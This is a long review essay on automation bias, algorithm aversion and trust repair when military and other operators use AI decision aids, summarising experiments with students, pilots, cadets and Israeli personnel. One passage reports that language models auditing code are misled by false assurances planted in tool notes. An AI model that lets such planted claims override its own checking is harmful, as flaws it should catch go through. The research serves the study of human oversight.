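These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of rank, as distinct from experience. A junior analyst who rejects a machine's recommendation may have to justify that to a superior who has already accepted it, while a student whom an experimenter has just made "co-pilot" has much less to lose.

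### Sharing responsibility

People often work less hard when others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A machine might have the same effect as a colleague. In the flight experiment, participants who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (the correlation was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had other causes.

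Skitka then tested whether a second person helps, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure, and telling participants to verify every message did not help.

If two people each miss 31 percent of the unannounced events and check independently, both should miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The pairs did so far more often. Shared responsibility may be the reason, but the experiment also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been too busy to check. In either case, an armed force that adds a second approver to a targeting cell can end up with little more checking than one approver provides.

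### Turning attention elsewhere

In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) kept volunteers busy steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the routine missed a fault. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

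The volunteers caught about a third of the faults that the routine missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. The gap appeared after some 20 minutes. Other volunteers, whose only task was to watch the gauges, caught nearly all the faults under both arrangements.

So the volunteers could spot the faults, but the other tasks drew their attention away. Neglected steering goes wrong within seconds, whereas an unwatched gauge usually causes no trouble. A busy person has little reason to check a routine that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes. However, a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because someone with three tasks has to neglect something.

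Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that attention also explains much of automation bias. They drew on experiments in which participants looked at readings that contradicted the aid but did not take them in, and followed the aid anyway. This falls between Skitka's two possibilities, because the participants neither skipped the evidence nor weighed and rejected it. A log showing that an analyst opened the original footage is therefore weak proof that the analyst checked the target.

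Attention does not fully explain why operators accept wrong output. If the participants with Skitka's aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it did not. They also found the work just as difficult as the group without the aid did. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies of partly automated cars also conflict. Some find that drivers look away from the road much more often when the system is on, and others do not.

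### How hard the output is to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* and found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically when that task was a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. After the 1993 experiment, many researchers had come to think that the bias arises only when people do several things at once. Few of the reviewed studies compared people using automation with a group working without it, so the review is better evidence that the bias occurs in single tasks than of how large it is.

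Checking takes less work in monitoring than in diagnosis, which helps to explain the results so far. A person can check a gauge alert by reading one number, but a doctor may have to repeat most of the reasoning to check a diagnosis, and then the machine has saved no work. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) mentions related findings that explanations of an AI's advice can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The farm truck with its irrigation pipes is a hard case by this standard, because an operator can easily look at the same dim frame again, but a second look won't show whether the machine is right.

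It is still uncertain whether task difficulty affects how often operators accept wrong output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants made both omission and commission errors, but neither task complexity nor interruptions changed how many they made. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

Findings on workload also conflict. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, lists three circumstances in which people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors: the aid has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. The prescribing experiment suggests that extra difficulty does not always make errors harder to catch. It may matter only above a certain level, or only when it takes people away from the evidence they would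 need.

Time pressure leads operators to accept wrong output partly because it keeps them from building up a picture of the situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators in process plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information. An analyst with 72 seconds per target is in much the same position, and may have time to read only the machine's summary.

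### Why better automation can make its rare failures worse

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, but most of her points apply to any machine that a person has to supervise. She based her argument on existing research and ran no new experiment.

Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. The operator no longer practises the task but has to perform it when it is most difficult. Otherwise, the operator has to watch for failures that almost never happen. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

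If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is doing so correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

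Later experiments tested part of this argument by comparing degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its degree is higher when it covers later stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage. Pooled results from 18 such experiments, most of them with students, show a trade-off, measured by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1.

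| Outcome | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The trade-off was much stronger in the experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses an action. In those experiments, the first correlation was +0.68 and the second was −0.90. If the pattern holds for targeting, users of software that recommends a strike would be less ready for a failure than users of software that only marks a vehicle.

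The breakdown result is about how well people did the job by hand after the automation stopped, not whether they accepted a plausible wrong answer. Omission and commission errors counted towards the awareness measure, where the relationship was weaker. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very few experiments. The method also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignored how large the differences were. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

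Where a more reliable system does make operators less watchful, they can still miss fewer errors overall. For example, an older system might make 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and its operators might miss 30 percent of them, or 30 errors. A better system might make only 10 errors in the same number of cases. Even if its operators have grown used to it being right and miss 80 percent of them, they miss only 8 errors.

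A tenfold improvement in the machine can increase the number of errors that get through only if operators previously caught more than nine in ten. If they had caught 95 of the older system's 100 errors, for example, 5 would have got through, compared with 8 for the better system. Skitka's participants caught fewer than half. Better automation will therefore usually reduce the number of errors that get through, but each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed. For a commander who relies on human review to stop a particular catastrophic error, the higher chance of missing that error matters more than the lower total.

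### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer can reject a wrong output only if they recognise that it is wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills fade without use, especially fine control and timing. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have them.

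Intelligence work may face the same problem. In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, Bellotti (2021), an engineer at a defence software company, described interviews with people in military surveillance. They said that analysts at every level had come up from the level below, where they had learned to judge images through hours of dull annotation. If software did the annotation, senior analysts would have to check its output without having had that training. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews, without measurements, but it matches what Bainbridge expected.

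Her last irony, which follows from this, is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. These systems tend to get less training money, because practice looks like a waste of time when a machine hardly ever fails.

### What fluent language models change

Language models write in confident prose, whereas older aids lit a lamp or displayed a short code. That prose may convey more confidence than its content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this strengthens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice in fluent and terse form and compare how often they followed it.

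There is better evidence that automation bias carries over to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a May 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians making diagnoses with a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. The trial supports the claim that language models can mislead trained people, but it doesn't show whether they do so more than a flashing alert would.

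Operators may also find it harder to judge when to trust language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. Newer models may have closed that gap, but any remaining gaps can still mislead users, because people normally assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one. An analyst impressed by a model's account of an enemy's plans may not think to check its count of the enemy's vehicles.

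When human reviewers are tired or hurried, a second AI model could do the checking. Liu and Gao tested how language models treat a tool's claims when auditing code for security flaws. They gave eleven model configurations pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes contained either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

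False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws in code by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check that was said to be missing and found it. People may also be more easily misled by false assurances. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Code is very different from drone footage, but if the pattern carries over, a model that reviews another system's output would be better at stopping false alarms than at finding what the first system wrongly cleared. In a strike review, the statement that no civilians are present could need the most checking.

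Language models could also affect how people acquire the skill to disagree with a machine. Liu and Gao cite recent work in which people who used the models for knowledge tasks felt strongly that they understood the material when the help was fluent, but learned the least. Bainbridge's operators had years of manual experience. New analysts who learn their subject from generated summaries might feel equally sure of their judgement with much less to base it on.

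## Do military personnel rely on AI too much or too little?

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from students, pilots and doctors. Soldiers might behave differently because they train to decide under pressure and their mistakes can kill people. Since 2022, researchers have run a few experiments in which military personnel, or other people given a military task, received advice from a machine. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, people reversed their answers more than half the time when a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's advice was random. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from human officers.

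Much of the contradiction arises because the experiments measured different things. Some recorded whether people followed wrong advice, while others recorded only whether people preferred a human source or what they said about AI in general.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

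Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and answered whose it was. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

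Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their "AI background", an index of knowledge about AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people with no background distrust AI, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot know when to check it.

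The curve fits that account, but it shows how often people changed their answers, which is different from automation bias. Someone who corrects a mistake on the AI's advice counts towards the 25 percent just like someone who drops a correct answer. A smaller analysis supports the account better. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, those with little AI background improved their answers in about half of the changes they made on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. The top end of the curve also depends on only the 25 respondents who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

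The description of the adviser also affected how often respondents followed the advice. They followed an extensively tested human analyst most often, but they followed an AI still in testing more often than a human still in training. They may have assumed that unfinished software makes fewer mistakes than a beginner.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. Their next experiment suggested that soldiers might.

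### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer in the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
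|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians but about equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. The finding that cadets are less prone to automation bias is better supported than the other two.

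The 3.9 and 9.0 percent rates probably understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they seem to include rounds where the AI's advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 in the comparison. Correcting for this, as in the last row of the table, roughly doubles the rates, but the cadets are still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice.

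The rejection figures fail the same check. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. That would require their first answer to have been wrong at least that often, but they had been right in 77 percent of practice rounds. Many of the 229, and probably most, must be rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The same applies to the civilians. So these data cannot show that rejection was more common than over-acceptance, or that military training does nothing to reduce rejection.

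It is also uncertain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education as the reason, since West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and the use of AI. But in their model, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in that they were all at an American academy, 72 percent of them were men, and they earned a small amount of course credit for taking part. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

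Moreover, the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a good argument about how well people identify the aircraft, but a weaker one about how they treat the algorithm's advice. If AI background affects how often people follow an algorithm, as Horowitz and Kahn found, civilians tested in 2025 might have behaved differently.

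One result does suggest good calibration. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the matched civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. The cadets were also more cautious in their opinions. More cadets than civilians found AI exciting, but on balance the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians agreed.

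### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to real targeting by recreating the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to select targets. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, set out the plan. Military personnel would assess intelligence about a target that came from either AI or human analysts, and the researchers would see which source the personnel deferred to more.

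The two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, far more than any other military experiment discussed here. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) adds that personnel approved strikes more readily on the word of human intelligence officers than on that of an AI, and that this gap disappeared once they received more detail. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

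The result seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will defer to a machine because it seems objective. But the experiment compared two sources of intelligence, and preferring one source does not show how well people catch errors in either. Suppose only half of the strikes that human analysts recommend deserve approval, and the same is true of those that AI recommends. If personnel approved 80 percent of the analysts' recommendations and 70 percent of the AI's, they would be averse to AI and still approve far too many of its targets.

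The preference for human analysts may also be reasonable. An officer who knows how human analysts work, but not how the software reached its conclusion, has some reason to demand more from the software when many civilians could die.

The link with civilian harm is also ambiguous, because rejecting the AI's advice in these scenarios meant holding fire. Personnel may have distrusted the AI in general, or they may have been reluctant to kill on its advice but willing to trust it on other matters. Testing their response to a system that warns of civilians in a building would distinguish between these explanations. If they discounted that warning too, their aversion to AI would put civilians at greater risk.

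### Shooting or holding fire

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested what people do when a machine's output appears directly on a weapon's sight. In their experiments, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering colleagues 500 metres away. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, camera or phone, and had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried correct or incorrect text labels like those of target recognition software, and others had none.

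The first 54 trainees seemed to pay no attention to the labels. The team suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need help, so it darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels made no statistically significant difference in either version. The table shows how often trainees made the right decision in the clips with a rifle or camera.

| Labels | Clear video | Blurred video |
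|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that fears that such software will corrupt soldiers' decisions are premature and that hopes that it will improve them may be unfounded. Their samples are too small to support either conclusion firmly. For one situation in the blurred video, their model estimates an 87 percent chance of a correct decision with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. Even that 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter in combat.

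The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that about half of the labels the trainees saw were wrong, and that the trainees had been told to expect errors. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. That is a sensible response to such unreliable software, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat software that is right nine times in ten. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may just have been more comfortable relying on their own eyes.

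Trainees often misjudged what they saw. The camera had an unusual shape, and when a person in military clothing held it, the statistical model gives trainees only a 32 percent chance of correctly holding fire in the clear video and about 20 percent in the blurred one. Correct labels did not measurably help. The paper concludes from other figures that trainees hesitated to shoot, but those figures fit the model only if they mean that about 31 percent of the shots in the clear video were at someone holding a camera or phone. Trainees remained confident even when they were wrong. In a case like this, a reliable label could save an unarmed person if the gunner believed it.

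### Advice that nobody can check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of over-reliance in a military setting. In its first experiment, 135 participants carried out simulated drone strikes with advice from a humanlike robot. Each round began with eight aerial images shown in about five seconds, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to recall whether it showed an enemy or an ally. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. A reminder that errors could kill children helped make participants take the task seriously.

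Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8 percent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their decisions about whether to kill followed the same pattern. These results were the same whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, which used virtual robots of varying human likeness, participants again reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

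High stakes alone, then, do not make people resist a machine. But the participants did not follow it blindly, since they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. If they had reversed answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. They were also less confident in the answers they reversed (49 out of 100) than in those they kept (66). They were less likely to reverse an answer of "ally" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill.

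How much of this behaviour was "overtrust" depends on what participants could reasonably have believed. The robot said it was fallible, but nobody told participants how often it was right, and they never learned the result of a round. Someone who feels 49 percent sure and assumes that a machine built for the task will do better has a reason to switch. Participants also could not use the unmarked image to check the advice. An analyst who can reopen the footage can check it, but one who has only a single dim frame of a farm truck is in nearly the same position as the participants.

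### What officers say and what cadets do after three months

Senior officers sound much more sceptical than Holbrook's participants. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future US generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of an invented AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in features such as purpose, precision, human control, casualties and regulation. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects trust.

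On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between a person and a machine. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with none. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An earlier survey of US cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also found little support for handing decisions entirely to machines.

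Lushenko takes these results as evidence that soldiers do not defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers have demanding standards, but the survey gave them no recommendations to judge, so it did not test whether they apply those standards when using a system. An officer who wants 95 percent precision from a strike system might still approve its fortieth recommendation of the night without checking it. The ratings also mix trust in the machine with approval of the operation. An officer could give a system a low score because it would kill a thousand civilians, while still expecting it to work exactly as described.

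These encounters were all brief, but in *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US cadets who worked in a simulated command post for three months of a military studies course. Forty-one had a robot assistant and 21 had a human one. Both kinds of assistant helped gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats.

At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians, with five options ranging from one extreme to the other. The assistant then recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 then changed their answer, and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant did too. When the assistant next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, and about half of the 30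 returned to their original answer.

The cadets seem to have been about as open to a robot's moral advice as to a person's, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was neither over-reliance nor a mistake. Some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again, and no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice for comparison. The effect of the three months is also unknown, because no cadets received the same advice from an assistant they had just met.

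### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments by what participants did and how accurate the advice was.

| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Accuracy of the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Kept or changed an answer | Right or wrong at random |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Kept or changed an answer | Right or wrong at random |
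| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approved or rejected a strike | Comparison by source, not accuracy |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shot or held fire | About half of the labels wrong |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in the first experiment | Kept or changed an answer | Random |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Rated their trust | No advice |
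| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | Kept or changed a moral judgement | No correct answer |

The cadets could check the advice more easily than Holbrook's participants, which probably explains much of the gap between them. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could see the wings and tail and had a guide showing what to look for, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Other differences could have contributed, including the robot's humanlike manner and the spoken reaction that always came with its advice, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of checking.

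In the aircraft experiments and Holbrook's, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had already looked at the evidence, which people with automation bias often fail to do. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, usually sees the picture already labelled. The experiments therefore measure whether people give up a judgement they have already made, and could miss analysts who never make their own. They also could not detect omission errors, because the adviser always offered an opinion when participants had a chance to reconsider.

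None of the experiments gave people time to become complacent with a good system and then tested whether they caught its mistakes. In the classic experiment on complacency, people became complacent after about 20 minutes. The cadets had ten rounds with advisers that were wrong about half the time, and the Australian trainees noticed errors almost at once. Real targeting software may be right for days at a time. Tossell's cadets did work with the same assistant for months, but their final test was a moral dilemma rather than a mistake to catch.

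Time pressure differed too, though perhaps less than the descriptions suggest. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft, while some of the Australian trainees found their 20-second clips too slow to feel urgent. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to answer and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. No experiment reproduced a long queue, in which checking one target leaves less time for the next.

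Stakes are harder to compare, because simulated deaths don't carry the weight of real ones. Shereshevsky cites earlier research suggesting that people become more reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and the Israeli results fit that. Holbrook's results do not, even though the researchers reminded participants of the children they might kill. One possible reason is that the Israeli personnel could reject the AI's target by withholding approval, whereas Holbrook's participants had to say whether the image showed enemies or allies and had little besides the robot to guide them.

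What people say about an aid can differ from what they do with it. After the blurred clips with wrong labels, the Australian trainees said in 45 percent of cases that the labels had made their decisions worse. The experiment found no such effect on their decisions, though it may have been too small to detect one. Lushenko's survey covers only what respondents said, not what they did.

### Which error deserves more worry?

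People who worry mainly about over-reliance still have a strong case even if they accept the Israeli findings. A wrongful strike cannot be undone, while a unit that rejects a correct target can often come back to it. The legal article *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* argues that cognitive bias, system error and speed can all distort human oversight, and no experiment on military personnel has yet combined the three. News reports described officers in Gaza approving targets within seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably incorrect.

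The number of targets AI can generate strengthens this case, because an army that approves a smaller share of AI's targets than of human analysts' can still kill many more people by mistake. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of the human analysts' targets but, because they are wary of AI, only 45 percent of the machine's. Approved strikes would still rise from 90 a year to more than 8,000. If even one approval in a hundred were wrong, wrongful strikes would rise from about one a year to about 80.

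Commanders can also create over-reliance on AI, even when their personnel are unbiased. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments where people decide alone, with no superior waiting for an answer, cannot detect this.

Experiments on military personnel have produced little direct evidence of deference to AI, which is the first reason to take rejection as seriously as over-reliance. The cadets mostly resisted wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. But the cadets' rejection rate is unreliable, the Israeli experiments did not score participants against a correct answer, and the Australian trainees had reason to ignore their labels. The findings weaken the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they do not establish that soldiers reject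 good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

A better argument for equal concern is that rejecting correct AI output can also kill people, and that this danger tends to be overlooked. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action when the results are the same. Their military example is the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655, in which the crew of a US warship acted on a belief that contradicted their own combat system. They note that a political declaration on military AI with nearly 60 signatories and a draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons both call on states to reduce automation bias. If armed forces respond by teaching general suspicion of machines, they could produce more reviewers like the suspicious one in the thousand-object example, who rejected 7 of the 18 hostile objects the software had found.

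Whether it is worse to accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one depends largely on what the system recommends. Civilians can die if an operator accepts a mistaken proposal to strike, or rejects a correct report that the person in the sights is holding a camera. Holbrook's participants leaned towards caution, since they were more reluctant to give up an "ally" identification than an "enemy" one. That habit would protect civilians in a targeting cell, but it could get an air-defence crew killed when drones are inbound. A single rate of "trust in AI" for a whole force would therefore be of little use to its commanders, who would need to know how often their people accept wrong proposals to strike and, separately, how often they dismiss correct warnings.

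## How does trust change after a system fails, and can it be restored?

Both of those rates can change within a single shift, because operators revise their opinion of a system as they watch it work. Research on how trust changes has mainly used students, online volunteers and laboratory robots. It is better evidence of whether trust rises or falls than of how much trust a soldier would lose after a strike on the wrong house.

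### What a first failure does

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students initially assumed that the aid was trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and increased the students' trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

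*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. In its five studies, 2,367 participants and a statistical model forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. The participants' errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent larger for the states.

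In four of the five studies, participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a human's forecasts, both, or neither, and then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. In all four, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human.

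Seeing a model's results sometimes had a modest effect on whether people chose it. In the largest study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among them, 63 percent of those who had not seen its results chose the model, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

The same study shows that a more accurate opinion of a machine can lead to a worse decision. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected 15 or 16, and the true figure was 6. Estimates of their own performance also fell with experience, from about 17 to about 9, against a true figure of 2. Both estimates became more accurate, and people still expected the model to do better than they would, but fewer used it. They seem to have compared the model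 with the perfection they had hoped for, although their bonus depended on whether it was better than they were.

Later work narrows the claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the 2015 studies, where participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model err. Those participants also had to rely on the model entirely or not at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An imagery analyst who can correct individual labels is closer to this situation than to the one in the 2015 studies.

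### Which failures cost the most trust

Errors on easy tasks can damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets and varied whether it failed on easy or difficult images. People whose aid had failed on easy images trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, so they performed worse overall.

Failure on an easy task predicts failure on harder ones less reliably for a learned model than for a person, because the model's abilities can be very uneven. A person who misses an obvious tank would probably miss a camouflaged one too, so it is natural to judge software the same way. An analyst who sees the software label a clearly visible tank as a bus may then ignore it when it finds a launcher under netting, where its help would be most useful.

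The timing of a failure also affects trust, although the usual way of measuring trust can miss the effect. Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run, and recorded their trust throughout. Early drops reduced trust, but a questionnaire at the end did not show this loss. An armed force that surveys operators only after an exercise could overlook a period when they had stopped using the system.

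Errors with worse consequences also reduce trust more. Rossi and colleagues (2017) showed people storyboards of a household robot making small or large errors and asked whether they would rely on it in an emergency. Trust fell more when the errors were larger. Storyboards are a weak substitute for experience, and no experiment can ethically reproduce the most important consequence of a targeting error, which is killing the wrong people.

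### False alarms and misses

False alarms can be expected to slow operators' responses to alerts, while misses can be expected to make them watch the raw data more. If a drone alarm often sounds for birds, a gunner learns to check the sky before reacting, which wastes seconds when a real drone arrives. If the alarm sometimes stays silent while a drone passes overhead, the gunner learns that silence does not mean safety and keeps returning to the camera feed, which leaves less time for other work.

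Experiments support this division only in part. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target and monitor a system with an aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Misses appeared to change only how much the students relied on the aid's silence. False alarms changed both this reliance and the students' response to alerts, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. One likely reason is that people notice every false alarm they check, but notice a miss only if they find what the aid missed. A person who doubts the alarms may also start watching the gauges, because that is the only way to check whether the alarms are right.

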